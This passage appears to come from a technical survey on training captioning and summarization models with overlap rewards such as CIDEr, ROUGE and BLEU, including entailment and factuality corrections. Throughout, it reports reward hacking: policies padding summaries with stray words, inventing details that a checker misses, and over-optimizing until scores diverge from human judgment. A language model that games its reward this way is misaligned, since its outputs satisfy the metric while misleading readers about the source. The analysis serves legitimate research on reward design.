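These scores are very high. Before any reward training, Pasunuru and Bansal's model averaged 44.6 on one of their two video collections and 83.9 on the other. They chose the examples to make their point, so the table doesn't show how often wrong captions score this well, but it does show that training on CIDEr can strongly reinforce a caption that wrongly puts a whale in a swimming pool.

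Their corrected reward, CIDEnt, subtracts a fixed amount λ when the entailment score Ent is below a threshold β:

$$\text{CIDEnt} = \begin{cases}\text{CIDEr}-\lambda & \text{if } \text{Ent}<\beta\\ \text{CIDEr} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

They set λ to about the average CIDEr of the model before reward training. On MSR-VTT, the larger collection, λ is 0.45, or 45 points on the printed scale. A caption with average overlap that fails the entailment check therefore earns a reward of about zero.

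A caption with very high overlap keeps most of its reward despite the penalty. The whale caption would still score 147.5 with a λ of 0.45, and 117.5 with the 0.75 that Pasunuru and Bansal used for the other collection. Both scores are well above average. The baseline in the update is predicted from the policy's internal state. If that prediction is near the average, the update still makes the whale caption more probable, but by a smaller step than without the penalty. A more conservative reward would give such a caption no credit. Pasunuru and Bansal chose subtraction because it preserves the differences between captions that fail. If all of them had received the same low reward, the policy could not have learned that some were better than others.

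The threshold β is 0.33 because the checker divides its probability among three labels. If entailment has less than a third, contradiction or neutral must be more likely. But the rule is lenient in doubtful cases. A caption with 0.40 for entailment and 0.55 for neutral passes, even though it is more likely than not to be unsupported by the checker's own probabilities.

The checker compares the caption with every reference, and Ent is the highest of the resulting probabilities. MSR-VTT has 20 references per video and YouTube2Text about 40, so a caption passes if any one of them seems to entail it. This protects a caption that mentions something only one annotator noticed, but it also makes the checker more likely to accept a false caption. If the checker wrongly accepted a certain false caption 2% of the time, independently for each reference, the chance of it accepting the caption against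 at least one of 20 references would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. With 40 references it would be 55%. In practice, errors for similar references would tend to coincide, so the chance would be lower.

An entailment check would not work as the only reward, because nearly any reference about a man entails "a man is doing something". The CIDEr term rewards the policy for saying more. In *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem with CHAIR as a reward, since a model can improve its score by naming fewer objects. They therefore combine the share of named objects that are in the image with the share of the image's objects that the caption names. With that reward and a KL penalty, they report up to 41% less object hallucination on COCO than in the starting model.

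### Results on two collections of videos

Pasunuru and Bansal compared a baseline trained on next-word prediction with a model trained on CIDEr and one trained on CIDEnt. Both reward-trained models started from the baseline and used a mixed loss.

| Collection | Training | CIDEr | CIDEnt | Captions failing the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSR-VTT | Next word only | 44.6 | 34.4 | 23% |
| MSR-VTT | CIDEr reward | 51.0 | 37.4 | 30% |
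| MSR-VTT | CIDEnt reward | 51.7 | 44.0 | 17% |
| YouTube2Text | Next word only | 83.9 | 68.1 | 21% |
| YouTube2Text | CIDEr reward | 89.4 | 69.4 | 27% |
| YouTube2Text | CIDEnt reward | 88.6 | 71.6 | 23% |

The last column is calculated from the rule, assuming that the same λ applies in training and in the test. The average CIDEnt equals the average CIDEr minus λ times the share of captions that fail. For the MSR-VTT baseline, that share is (44.6 − 34.4)/45, or 23%. On both collections, the CIDEr reward increased the share of captions that no reference seemed to entail. This agrees with the CHAIR results, although the task and the way of detecting errors are different.

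The entailment penalty reduced the failures on MSR-VTT to 17%, below the baseline, without lowering CIDEr. On YouTube2Text it reversed only part of the rise in failures, and CIDEr fell slightly. Pasunuru and Bansal say that the very small YouTube2Text development set, 100 clips, caused problems with tuning.

The share of failures is not independent evidence that the captions became more faithful, because the policy trained against the same checker. It may have learned partly to avoid false details and partly to produce the false details that the checker misses. Human judgments are better evidence here. Raters saw pairs of captions for 250 MSR-VTT videos, without knowing which model had written which, and chose the more relevant and the more coherent one:

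| Comparison | Question | First model wins | Second model wins | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline against CIDEr reward | Relevance | 13.6% | 21.6% | 64.8% |
| Baseline against CIDEr reward | Coherence | 4.0% | 3.2% | 92.8% |
| CIDEr reward against CIDEnt reward | Relevance | 11.6% | 18.4% | 70.0% |
| CIDEr reward against CIDEnt reward | Coherence | 2.8% | 2.8% | 94.6% |

On relevance, the corrected model won 46 comparisons and lost 29, and raters saw no difference in the other 175. Pasunuru and Bansal report this as significant (*p* < 0.03). A two-sided sign test on the 75 decided pairs gives a *p*-value of about 0.06, so the corrected model's captions are probably more relevant, but the evidence is not strong. On YouTube2Text, the corrected model won 13.6% of comparisons with the CIDEr model and lost 8.4%.

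The coherence results fit the prediction that reward training would leave the captions about as readable as before. The relevance results are harder to explain, because raters preferred the CIDEr model to the baseline although more of its captions failed the entailment check. One of the paper's examples suggests an explanation. For a video of a band performing a song, the baseline's caption described a person playing a video game. The CIDEr model produced "A band is playing a video game", and the CIDEnt model produced "A band is performing a song". A rater who has to pick the more relevant caption would choose the CIDEr model's over the baseline's because it mentions the band, even though it gets the activity wrong. CIDEr training can improve captions overall and still make unsupported details more common.

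The entailment penalty was not the only difference between the CIDEr and CIDEnt models for MSR-VTT. The mixed loss gave imitation of the references a weight of 0.0005 in the CIDEr model and 0.0010 in the CIDEnt model. Pasunuru and Bansal tuned their settings on validation data, which is normal practice, but some of the improvement could come from the extra imitation. That is less likely given the YouTube2Text results, where the CIDEnt model had the lower imitation weight and raters still preferred it.

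Pasunuru and Bansal also tried BLEU as the reward on MSR-VTT. BLEU scores went up, but human raters judged the captions worse than the baseline's. Adding the entailment penalty to BLEU raised the scores again, and raters still preferred the baseline. A reward based on SPICE, a metric that compares the objects, attributes and relations in two captions, produced long repetitive phrases. The entailment penalty can lower the reward of an unsupported caption, but the underlying metric still ranks all the captions that pass, and the penalty doesn't correct a poor ranking. This limits how far the MSR-VTT result with CIDEr applies to other overlap scores, although Pasunuru and Bansal later built an entailment-based reward for summaries.

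### How much the penalty discourages guessing

In the basketball example, the policy could guess the sport or write "a man is playing". A penalty for failing the check lowers the score of a wrong guess from *W* to *W* − λ. It does not touch the shorter caption, which the reference entails. Guessing now pays when

$$p > \frac{H-W+\lambda}{R-W+\lambda}$$

With BLEU as the score and an illustrative penalty of 0.45, a wrong guess scores 0.67 − 0.45 = 0.22, a right one scores 1, and the shorter caption scores 0.78. Guessing then has a higher expected score than the shorter caption only above about 72% confidence (0.56/0.78), up from 33% without the penalty. Compared with "a man is playing a sport", which scores 0.51, guessing has a higher expected score at any confidence without the penalty, but only above 37% with it.

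These numbers depend on the size of the penalty relative to the scale of the score. BLEU has a maximum of 1, whereas the version of CIDEr in these experiments has a theoretical maximum of 10. Multiplying the single-word CIDEr figures from the previous section by 10 gives 10 for a right guess, 0.8 for a wrong one and 2.9 for the shorter caption. Subtracting 0.45 from the wrong guess's score raises the threshold only from 22% to about 26%. With 20 references that all differ, real scores are far lower than 10, so the penalty has more effect. The calculation still shows why a λ equal to the average score does little about captions like the one with the whale, whose overlap is several times the average.

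The calculation also assumes that the checker catches every wrong guess. Its 92% accuracy on captions is an average over ordinary sentence pairs, and may not hold for the errors that CIDEr training tends to produce, where one plausible word is wrong. Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, tested checkers on this kind of error. They took captions from the standard training data and changed a single word or short phrase, so that a man with a saxophone became a man with an electric guitar. People's estimated accuracy on the task was 94.1%. One of the checkers was a reimplementation of the design that Pasunuru and Bansal had adapted, trained on the same collection of sentence pairs, and its accuracy fell from 84.7% on the ordinary test to 51.9% on the new one.

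This checker's accuracy varied greatly with the kind of word swapped. It was right for 97% of musical instruments and 85% of colours, but only 53% of drinks and 15% of countries. It scored 97.5% on synonyms, which Glockner and colleagues attribute to the many words the two sentences share rather than to any recognition of the synonym, so the entailment checker itself relied partly on word overlap. Its accuracy also fell as the swapped words became more similar in its internal representation, from 46% to 20% over the range they measured. This is a problem for a captioning reward, because a policy is most likely to confuse similar words.

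Some of these errors would do no harm in CIDEnt, because a caption still incurs the penalty if the checker calls a contradiction neutral. But if the checker misses half of the wrong guesses in the basketball example, the expected penalty falls from 0.45 to 0.225, and the threshold on the BLEU scale falls from 72% to 60%. Training would also reward the policy for learning which wrong words get past the checker. Later checkers do better on such sentences. Glockner and colleagues found that a checker with access to a dictionary of word relations reached 83.5% accuracy.

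### The caption as a stand-in for the video

Even a perfect entailment checker would compare the caption with what people wrote about the video. If the man is playing basketball on a roof and none of the 20 annotators mentions the roof, a caption that does mention it has 0.45 subtracted from its reward. The CHAIR results suggest that such omissions are common, since Rohrbach and colleagues needed object labels as well as captions to avoid counting real objects as hallucinated.

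Models that can inspect video have since made a direct check possible. Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning*, split each caption into small claims and have a large vision-language model check every claim against the video. A claim that the video supports and the reference also makes earns full credit. A supported claim that is missing from the reference earns half, and an unsupported one earns nothing. In simplified form, the precision part of the reward is

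$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{supported and in the reference} + 0.5\times\text{supported but not in the reference}}{\text{all claims in the caption}}$$

Suppose a caption makes ten claims, of which six match the reference, two are true additions and two are false. It scores (6 + 1)/10 = 0.7. The roof would now add to the reward instead of triggering a penalty. A second part of the reward measures how much of the reference the caption covers, with a limit on the credit for additions. Without that limit, the policy padded its captions with correct but redundant details.

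After reinforcement learning, the model's precision rose from 31.4% to 48.2% on DREAM-1K, a test that compares the events in a caption with those in a reference description, while its recall fell from 38.8% to 36.3%. A model trained with a reward that gave each caption one overall mark reached only 36.5% precision. The fall in recall suggests that some of the large gain in precision may come from describing the main events less fully.

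Checking against the source may matter less when the references are detailed. *VCap* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward model that compares a caption with a long machine-written reference and checks the image wherever the two disagree. Reinforcement learning with this reward raised the captioner's factuality score on one benchmark from 76.3 to 81.5. When the captioner was retrained with a reward model that had the reference but not the image, the score was still 81.4. With the image but no reference, it was 76.3, the same as before reinforcement learning. Lu and colleagues say this fits their design, in which the reference identifies the facts to check and the image is used to resolve disagreements. A single sentence such as "a man is playing basketball" identifies far fewer facts to check, so the missing roof is a more serious problem for the 2017 reward than for one with a reference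 that describes the whole scene.

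## Summarization trained on ROUGE

Training a news summarizer on an overlap score can spoil its summaries in two ways. The language can break down into fragments, which a reader notices from the summary alone. Or the summary can read well but make a claim that the article does not support, which a reader notices only by checking the article. Researchers who trained summarizers on ROUGE mostly asked people how readable and relevant the summaries were. Readability ratings are good evidence of whether the language has broken down, but almost no evidence of whether the article supports the summary's claims.

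### Readability with and without imitation

Paulus and colleagues trained the same summarizer in three ways on CNN/Daily Mail, which has about 287,000 training articles with short, human-written reference summaries. One version learned only to predict the next word. The other two started from that version and were trained further, one on a ROUGE-L reward alone and the other on the mixed loss. For 100 test articles, five people rated each summary from 1 to 10 for readability (how well written it was) and relevance (how well it captured the important parts of the article). They could see the article but did not know which model had produced which summary.

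| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next word only | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed loss | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained on the reward alone had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L and the lowest ratings. Its most common fault was a run of short, cut-off sentences towards the end. With the mixed loss, the gain in ROUGE-L was less than half as large, but the summaries were the most readable and relevant of the three.

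Imitation had more influence in that mixed loss than its weight of 0.0016 suggests (γ, the weight on the reward term, was 0.9984). The self-critical update scales the reward term by the difference between the sampled summary's score and the baseline's. If that difference is 0.05, the reward term's effective weight is about 0.05, or some 31 times that of imitation. Imitation also always pushes the model towards human sentences, whereas the reward difference changes sign from one sample to the next.

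The summaries of one article in the paper show both kinds of failure. The article reports that the racing driver Jenson Button could not start the Bahrain Grand Prix, and that Lewis Hamilton had finished ahead of his team-mate Nico Rosberg at every race that season. The reward-only model's summary had the highest ROUGE-1 of the three, 50.0, but it is broken into single words and fragments such as "In 11 races", and it attributes Hamilton's result to Button. The mixed-loss summary scored 44.0 and consists of complete sentences, but the article does not support one of them, "Button was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain".

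This example can't show that the reward caused the false claim, because the model trained only to predict the next word, which scored 41.6, also produced one. Its summary said that Button was in Azerbaijan for the first time since 2013, but according to the reference, Formula One would first race there the following season. Paulus and colleagues found from their ratings that training on the ROUGE reward alone damaged the language and that adding imitation repaired it. They did not count unsupported claims, so we can't tell whether the repaired summaries were any more faithful.

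### Why stray words raise the score

Overlap scores protect the grammar of a short caption, but ROUGE-L protects it much less at the end of a long summary. Treat the summary as one sequence, so that the score with β = 1 is *F* = 2·LCS/(*m* + *n*), and suppose the policy adds one more word, which has a probability *q* of extending the common subsequence. The expected score rises if

$$\frac{2(\text{LCS}+q)}{m+n+1} > \frac{2\,\text{LCS}}{m+n}, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad q > \frac{\text{LCS}}{m+n} = \frac{F}{2}$$

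At the reward-only model's average ROUGE-L of 0.39, adding a word raises the expected score if the word has more than about a 20% chance of matching. ROUGE-L allows gaps between matching words, so the added word doesn't have to continue a sentence. A stray "in" or "the" may well be likely enough to match, which would explain the fragments.

Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, and the resulting summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly. If this reward combined precision and recall in the same way, the same calculation may explain why. ROUGE-2 scores are around 0.16, so adding a word would raise the expected score if it had more than an 8% chance of completing a matching bigram.

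### Measuring lost content with questions

Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019), in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, repeated the experiment with a different summarizer and added a measure of content that does not count shared phrases. It works as follows:

1. A program takes a sentence from the article and hides a name in it, which makes a fill-in question such as "____ won the race in Bahrain".
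2. A question-answering model reads only the summary and tries to supply the name.
3. One score, the answer score, measures how far the model's answer agrees with the hidden name. Another, the confidence score, is the probability that the model gives to the correct name.
4. Both scores are averages over all the questions for the article.

The question-answering model can't answer if the summary omits the winner, and it will probably answer wrongly if the summary names the wrong driver. The measure can therefore lower the score for some swapped names, although it doesn't distinguish them from omissions. An invented claim doesn't lower the score if it conflicts with none of the questions. Garbled text does, because the question-answering model was trained on ordinary prose.

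Scialom and colleagues compared a baseline with several versions of it, each trained further on a different reward. One reward was ROUGE-L alone. Two others combined ROUGE-L with both question-answering scores, one with equal weights and the other with weights fitted to human ratings that Paulus and colleagues had collected. Three English speakers rated the summaries of 50 articles.

| Training | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Answer score | Confidence score | Readability | Relevance |
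|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 17.78 | 37.44 | 14.91 | 40.12 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 16.30 | 41.60 | 13.64 | 37.90 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| Combined, equal weights | 18.06 | 38.33 | 16.06 | 41.01 | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| Combined, fitted weights | 17.81 | 37.94 | 15.19 | 41.39 | 6.96 | 6.21 |

Training on ROUGE-L raised that score by more than four points and lowered every other score in the table. The drop in ROUGE-2 suggests that the policy was matching scattered words rather than whole phrases. The summaries often began sensibly but became meaningless as they got longer. Scialom and colleagues suggest that the policy was raising ROUGE by discarding what it had learned about language from imitation.

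The lower question-answering scores are evidence that less of the article's content could be recovered from the summaries. They are only weak evidence of invented content, since text that the question-answering model can't parse would also lower the scores. Readability fell by almost five points and relevance by only a third of a point, so broken language probably accounts for much of the drop in question-answering scores.

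All of these runs used a mixed loss, including the one with the ROUGE-L reward, so adding imitation doesn't guarantee readable text. The amount of imitation also matters. The runs with combined rewards gave imitation a weight of 0.5, against 0.0016 in the experiment by Paulus and colleagues. If the weight in the ROUGE-L run was closer to 0.0016, some of the difference in readability comes from the extra imitation rather than the better reward. The two combined rewards are easier to compare because both runs gave imitation the same weight. The version with equal weights relied more on ROUGE-L, and its summaries scored about a point lower for readability.

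### Choosing the best of 2,048 summaries

Best-of-N selection tests a score without training anything, which removes one source of broken language. Stiennon and colleagues applied it to Reddit posts, with the posters' own summaries as references. They sampled up to 2,048 summaries per post from a 1.3-billion-parameter model that had learned by imitation to summarize such posts, then kept the one rated highest by either ROUGE or a reward model trained on human preferences. Paid labelers judged the quality of the selected summaries.

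As N grew, quality under ROUGE selection rose, peaked and then declined. With any of the three learned reward models, quality peaked later and at a substantially higher level, then declined much more slowly. Selecting by ROUGE therefore helps as long as N is small.

A large N is a smaller change than it seems. The KL divergence between best-of-N selection and the original model is

$$\text{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

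The divergence from the starting model is 1.2 for N = 8, 3.2 for N = 64 and 6.6 for N = 2,048. The 1.3-billion-parameter policy that Stiennon and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences reached a divergence of 18. Selecting summaries by ROUGE stopped helping at a much smaller divergence.

The test gave ROUGE one advantage, because the selection had access to the reference for each post. But selecting for overlap with the reference could at best produce a copy of it, which would only tie with it. A model of human preferences can score a better summary above the reference, and labelers preferred the summaries of the trained 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the human-written ones 61% of the time.

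All the candidates came from the same fairly fluent model, so the summaries probably did not get worse by breaking into fragments. The experiment shows that selecting too hard on ROUGE makes summaries worse. But the labelers chose the better summary overall, based on qualities including accuracy, clarity and how well it represented the post, so their choices do not show how much of the harm came from unsupported details.

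Pairwise comparisons suggest why the improvement ends. For pairs of summaries from the imitation-trained models, ROUGE agreed with a labeler roughly 57% of the time. For pairs from the model trained on human feedback, which were better on average, agreement fell to about 50%, or chance. A reward model with 6.7 billion parameters still agreed with labelers 62% of the time. In 97% of cases, it also scored an original summary higher than a version with the people's roles swapped. Word overlap penalizes that error less than it penalizes many accurate paraphrases.

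As Stiennon and colleagues optimized policies more strongly against an early learned reward model, summary quality first improved and then fell, until the model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences. They regard this as the same kind of over-optimization that happens with ROUGE.

A learned reward also did better than ROUGE in a reinforcement learning experiment on news articles. Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, first compared ROUGE with human ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 articles. ROUGE-L had a correlation of 0.27 with the ratings, and only 39% of the summaries it identified as good had good human ratings. The researchers then trained the same summarizer twice, once on a reward learned from those ratings and once on ROUGE. On 20 articles, people gave the first version an average rating of 2.20 out of 3 and the second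 1.75, even though the first version's ROUGE-L score was a point lower.

The three raters in that study combined faithfulness, informativeness, conciseness and grammar in a single rating, so faithfulness can't be judged separately. The reward trained only the part of the system that picks sentences from the article, while another part rewrote them. Some summaries contained false statements, but any introduced in the rewriting can't be attributed to the ROUGE reward. Repetition may explain some of the difference, since six of the 20 summaries from the ROUGE-trained version contained redundant sentences, compared with two from the other version.

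### A dropped "not" in a radiology report

In medicine, one missing word can reverse a diagnosis. If a radiologist's summary reads "pneumonia is not seen" and the model writes "pneumonia is seen", the ROUGE-L score is 6/7, or 0.86. The correct output "there is no pneumonia" scores 0.25. Zhang, Merck and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary*, tried to correct this by adding a second reward for getting the medical facts right.

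The task was to turn the detailed findings from a chest X-ray into the short summary that a radiologist writes at the end of the report. The data included about 131,000 reports from Stanford University Hospital and 140,000 from Rhode Island Hospital. In one report, both the findings and the human summary described a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). A possible output beginning "no pneumothorax is observed" scored 0.77 on ROUGE-L, while a correct but wordier one scored 0.44.

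To compute correctness, they used CheXpert, a rule-based program that reads a report and records whether each of 14 observations, such as pneumonia or fluid around the lung, is present. They ran it on the output and on the human summary and compared the results for a subset of *m* observations:

$$r_{\text{correct}} = \frac{\text{observations with the same status in both summaries}}{m}$$

The combined reward is a weighted sum of this correctness reward and ROUGE-L. Changing "is not seen" to "is seen" now lowers the correctness reward by 1/*m*, however many words the two sentences share. The reward falls by the same amount whether the summary misses a disease or invents one.

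The penalty for a single false diagnosis can still be small, because most observations are absent from most reports. In one Rhode Island case, the findings noted that an area of lung disease seen on earlier X-rays was "no longer evident". The baseline model, trained only to imitate, left out the negation and wrote that the disease could be pneumonia or two other conditions, but its correctness score was 0.75. The model trained on both rewards correctly wrote that there was no acute abnormality.

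Zhang and colleagues used a stricter measure for evaluation, because a model that always reported no disease would get most observations right. They computed F1, which combines precision and recall, for each observation across the whole test set and averaged the scores. All three reward-trained versions kept an imitation term in the loss.

| Training | Stanford: ROUGE-L | Stanford: factual F1 | Rhode Island: ROUGE-L | Rhode Island: factual F1 |
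|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next word only | 46.6 | 55.9 | 52.2 | 69.3 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 49.5 | 63.2 | 55.7 | 73.3 |
| Correctness reward | 48.0 | 65.9 | 52.9 | 75.4 |
| Both rewards | 49.3 | 64.5 | 54.7 | 74.8 |

On the Stanford reports, the ROUGE reward alone raised factual F1 by 7.3 points, and adding the correctness reward raised it by only 1.3 more. On the Rhode Island reports, the gains were 4.0 and 1.5 points. Training on word overlap therefore made the summaries more accurate by this measure. This is surprising because a wrong noun lowers ROUGE only slightly, which might lead one to expect the opposite.

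This may be because the policy had the findings as input, so it seldom had to guess. Captioning models similarly hallucinated less when they received the correct object names. Another possible reason is that radiologists tend to describe the same observation in similar words, so shared wording is a better sign of shared facts in radiology reports than in news.

The baseline also had a lot of room to improve. It wrote "no significant interval change" in 34% of its Stanford summaries, twice as often as radiologists did. That phrase is easy to produce and often leaves out important findings. In one case, the summary omitted fluid in and around the lungs and scored 0.33 for correctness. A reward for matching the human summary encourages the policy to mention such findings. Since factual F1 counts omissions as well as false claims, much of the gain from ROUGE may come from fewer omissions.

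Two radiologists then compared the summaries for 50 Stanford reports without knowing where each came from. On correctness and completeness, the model trained on both rewards beat the baseline in 31% of comparisons and lost in 14%. On fluency, it won 7% and lost 33%. Training on both rewards therefore made the summaries more accurate but somewhat less fluent, the reverse of the failure in which a fluent summary contains a false claim. The radiologists did not rate the model trained on ROUGE alone, so the only evidence that ROUGE alone improved accuracy comes from CheXpert.

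CheXpert compared each output with the human summary rather than the findings, because the findings were written in a different style, on which it was less accurate. An output could lose points for correctly mentioning a minor finding that the radiologist had left out of the summary. CheXpert also recorded only whether an observation was present, so it would miss a wrong adjective.

### Fluent summaries that the article does not support

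To show that ROUGE training produces fluent but unsupported text, researchers need to check a model's summaries against the article, both before and after training. *Improving Factuality of Abstractive Summarization without Sacrificing Summary Quality* (Dixit, Wang and Chen, 2023) comes close to doing this. One of the systems it compares is BRIO, a 2022 method that trains a summarizer to give higher probability to its candidate summaries with higher ROUGE scores. BRIO is not reinforcement learning, but it also trains the model to favour word overlap with the reference summary.

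Dixit and colleagues used two automatic checkers that compare a summary with its article. FactCC classifies each summary as faithful or not, and a higher score is better. DAE tests whether the article entails the relations between words in the summary, and it reports an error rate, so lower is better. They compared their own method, EFactSum, with two ordinary summarizers, BART and PEGASUS, on CNN/Daily Mail and XSum, a collection of news articles with very short summaries.

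| Collection | Model | ROUGE-L | FactCC | DAE error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | BART | 39.41 | 49.07 | 0.049 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | BRIO | 44.02 | 30.35 | 0.093 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | EFactSum | 40.92 | 60.74 | 0.041 |
| XSum | PEGASUS | 39.26 | 24.33 | 0.426 |
| XSum | BRIO | 40.13 | 21.47 | 0.452 |
| XSum | EFactSum | 39.45 | 30.48 | 0.417 |

On CNN/Daily Mail, BRIO gained 4.6 points of ROUGE-L over BART while its DAE error rate nearly doubled and its FactCC score fell by more than a third. On XSum, both the gain in overlap and the loss in faithfulness were small. BRIO learns from candidate summaries that an already fluent model wrote, so its summaries probably still read well, but nobody rated readability in this comparison.

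The size of the loss is also uncertain, because no person checked the summaries for errors. A summarizer can look more faithful by copying more of the article, and Dixit and colleagues adjust some scores for this, but not BRIO's. Some of BRIO's apparent errors could therefore be correct rewordings that the automatic checkers failed to recognize. Still, two different checkers detected a loss in both collections, which is better evidence of unsupported content than the readability ratings from the reinforcement learning experiments.

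The results for EFactSum suggest that higher overlap doesn't have to come with more errors. EFactSum learns to rank summaries that FactCC accepts above those it rejects, and uses ROUGE to choose which examples of each to learn from. Its FactCC score improved partly because it was trained on FactCC, but the DAE error rate also fell in both collections, and ROUGE-L rose slightly. Without the ROUGE step, the XSum version had nearly the same FactCC score, but its ROUGE-L was about a point lower. ROUGE seems useful for choosing among summaries once a separate check has dealt with faithfulness.

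## Instruction following trained on BLEU

The strongest evidence in favour of overlap rewards comes from general instruction following, where a model answers requests such as "write four headlines about bio-energy". Chang and colleagues found in 2025 that training on BLEU improved language models about as much as training on a learned reward model, and the resulting answers contained slightly fewer unsupported claims. This is surprising because one reference answer seems a poor guide to quality when many different answers would do.

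### Agreement with human preferences

Before training anything, the researchers tested how often BLEU picks the answer that people prefer. They took 889 requests from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two language models, and left out ties. The requests have no reference answers, so other language models wrote the references.

| Way of choosing the better answer | Agreement with users |
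|---|---|
| Always the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU with one reference, by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU with five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

The figure for the largest reward model is 75.6% in the paper's introduction but 77.6% in its results section, so BLEU is behind by either 1.4 or 3.4 points. With 889 requests, each percentage has a margin of error of about three points, so BLEU was close to the reward models but probably a little worse.

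The result depends heavily on where the references come from. With references from a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, agreement was 60.9%, worse than always choosing the longer answer. References from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, gave only 69.5%, probably because they were on average 4.5 times as long as the answers being scored.

These pairs often differed in several ways at once. One user asked for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The preferred answer scored 0.18 and the other 0.10, partly because the preferred one matched the reference's figure of 6.1 billion and partly because it matched the headings for the two languages. A single wrong fact affects BLEU far less. A 300-word answer that copies its reference except for one wrong date in the middle still scores 0.99.

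### Training on 5,000 difficult requests

Chang and colleagues collected 50,000 requests with reference answers, a little under half of them written by people and the rest by language models. They had the starting model answer each request and kept the 5,000 requests whose answers had the lowest BLEU scores. They then trained the model on those requests with GRPO, in a single pass of 1,250 steps. The model wrote eight answers to each request, and the reward for each answer was its BLEU score against a single reference. A second run used the smaller reward model instead of BLEU.

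They did this with three starting models. The two Qwen models had no official training as assistants, and they first trained the third, Llama, to imitate the references for all 50,000 requests. The table shows averages over four benchmarks, where GPT-4.1 mini, another language model, judged the answers.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
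| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Imitation, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Imitation, 1,250 steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| Developer's own assistant version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

The random reward is an important control because some Qwen models had improved at mathematics even when trained with random rewards. Here, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's average by one point and lowered the smaller Qwen model's by more than four. Nearly all of Qwen2.5-7B's ten-point gain with BLEU therefore came from the BLEU reward itself.

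Choosing the requests by their BLEU scores doesn't seem to have put the reward model at a disadvantage. Training Qwen2.5-7B on the 5,000 requests that the reward model itself rated lowest gave an average of 45.8, almost the same as before.

Training the model to imitate the same references for as many steps worked slightly better than training on BLEU for Qwen2.5-7B, clearly better for Qwen2.5-3B and about equally well for Llama. Chang and colleagues point out that the two methods work too differently for a strictly fair comparison. Still, these results are better evidence that BLEU can replace a reward model than that it improves on imitation.

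Two of the paper's co-authors, neither of whom had set up the comparison, also judged answers from the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 120 requests, without knowing which was which. One rated the BLEU version at least as good in 67.5% of cases. The other did so in 52.5% and preferred the reward-model version in the remaining 47.5%. The two raters agreed only moderately. The results suggest that the two versions are of similar quality, but they don't establish it firmly.

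### Factual accuracy

A model could score well on these benchmarks and still get details wrong, so Chang and colleagues also checked facts with VeriScore. It splits an answer into claims, searches the web for each and uses a language model to decide whether the top ten results support it. Precision is the share of claims that the search results support. The combined score, F1, also rewards an answer for making enough supported claims.

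| Questions | Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA, 200 questions | Imitation | 57.2 | 45.0 |
| FreshQA | Reward model | 56.0 | 60.7 |
| FreshQA | BLEU | 63.9 | 60.5 |
| LongFact, 100 questions | Imitation | 82.6 | 81.6 |
| LongFact | Reward model | 81.6 | 87.0 |
| LongFact | BLEU | 84.9 | 89.0 |
| AskHistorians, 100 questions | Imitation | 48.4 | 51.4 |
| AskHistorians | Reward model | 45.0 | 50.5 |
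| AskHistorians | BLEU | 49.4 | 54.2 |

The BLEU-trained model had the highest precision on all three sets of questions. On FreshQA, which asks short factual questions, its F1 matched that of the reward-model version, even though that version wrote nearly twice as much.

The comparison leaves out the starting model, so these results do not show that BLEU training made the model more accurate than before. Precision may have risen, or it may have fallen by less than with the other methods. In the captioning experiments, researchers detected the rise in mentions of absent objects only because they had tested the same model before and after.

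The answers also still contained the kind of error that overlap scores penalize least. When asked how old the world's oldest living person was, all three versions of the model named Kane Tanaka, but each gave a different date of birth in 1903. VeriScore rejected all three dates, along with the BLEU version's claim that Tanaka was still alive in October 2023. VeriScore also makes mistakes. In the same answer, it accepted the claim that Tanaka lived through the Great Depression, then rejected a slightly reworded copy of that claim.

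VeriScore tests whether a claim is true, not whether a given source supports it. The training also rewarded resemblance to a reference answer, so the results are weak evidence of how well BLEU would work as a reward for summarizing an article or answering from a set of documents.

### Why BLEU may have worked here

The Qwen models could already write fluently and state many facts correctly, but they often failed to follow the request. Asked for headlines about bio-energy, the 7-billion-parameter model produced a programming exercise about baskets of fruit, with some Korean mixed in. Almost any relevant answer would share more words with the reference. Overlap scores are therefore good at detecting this kind of failure, just as CIDEr is good at detecting a caption that describes the wrong photograph.

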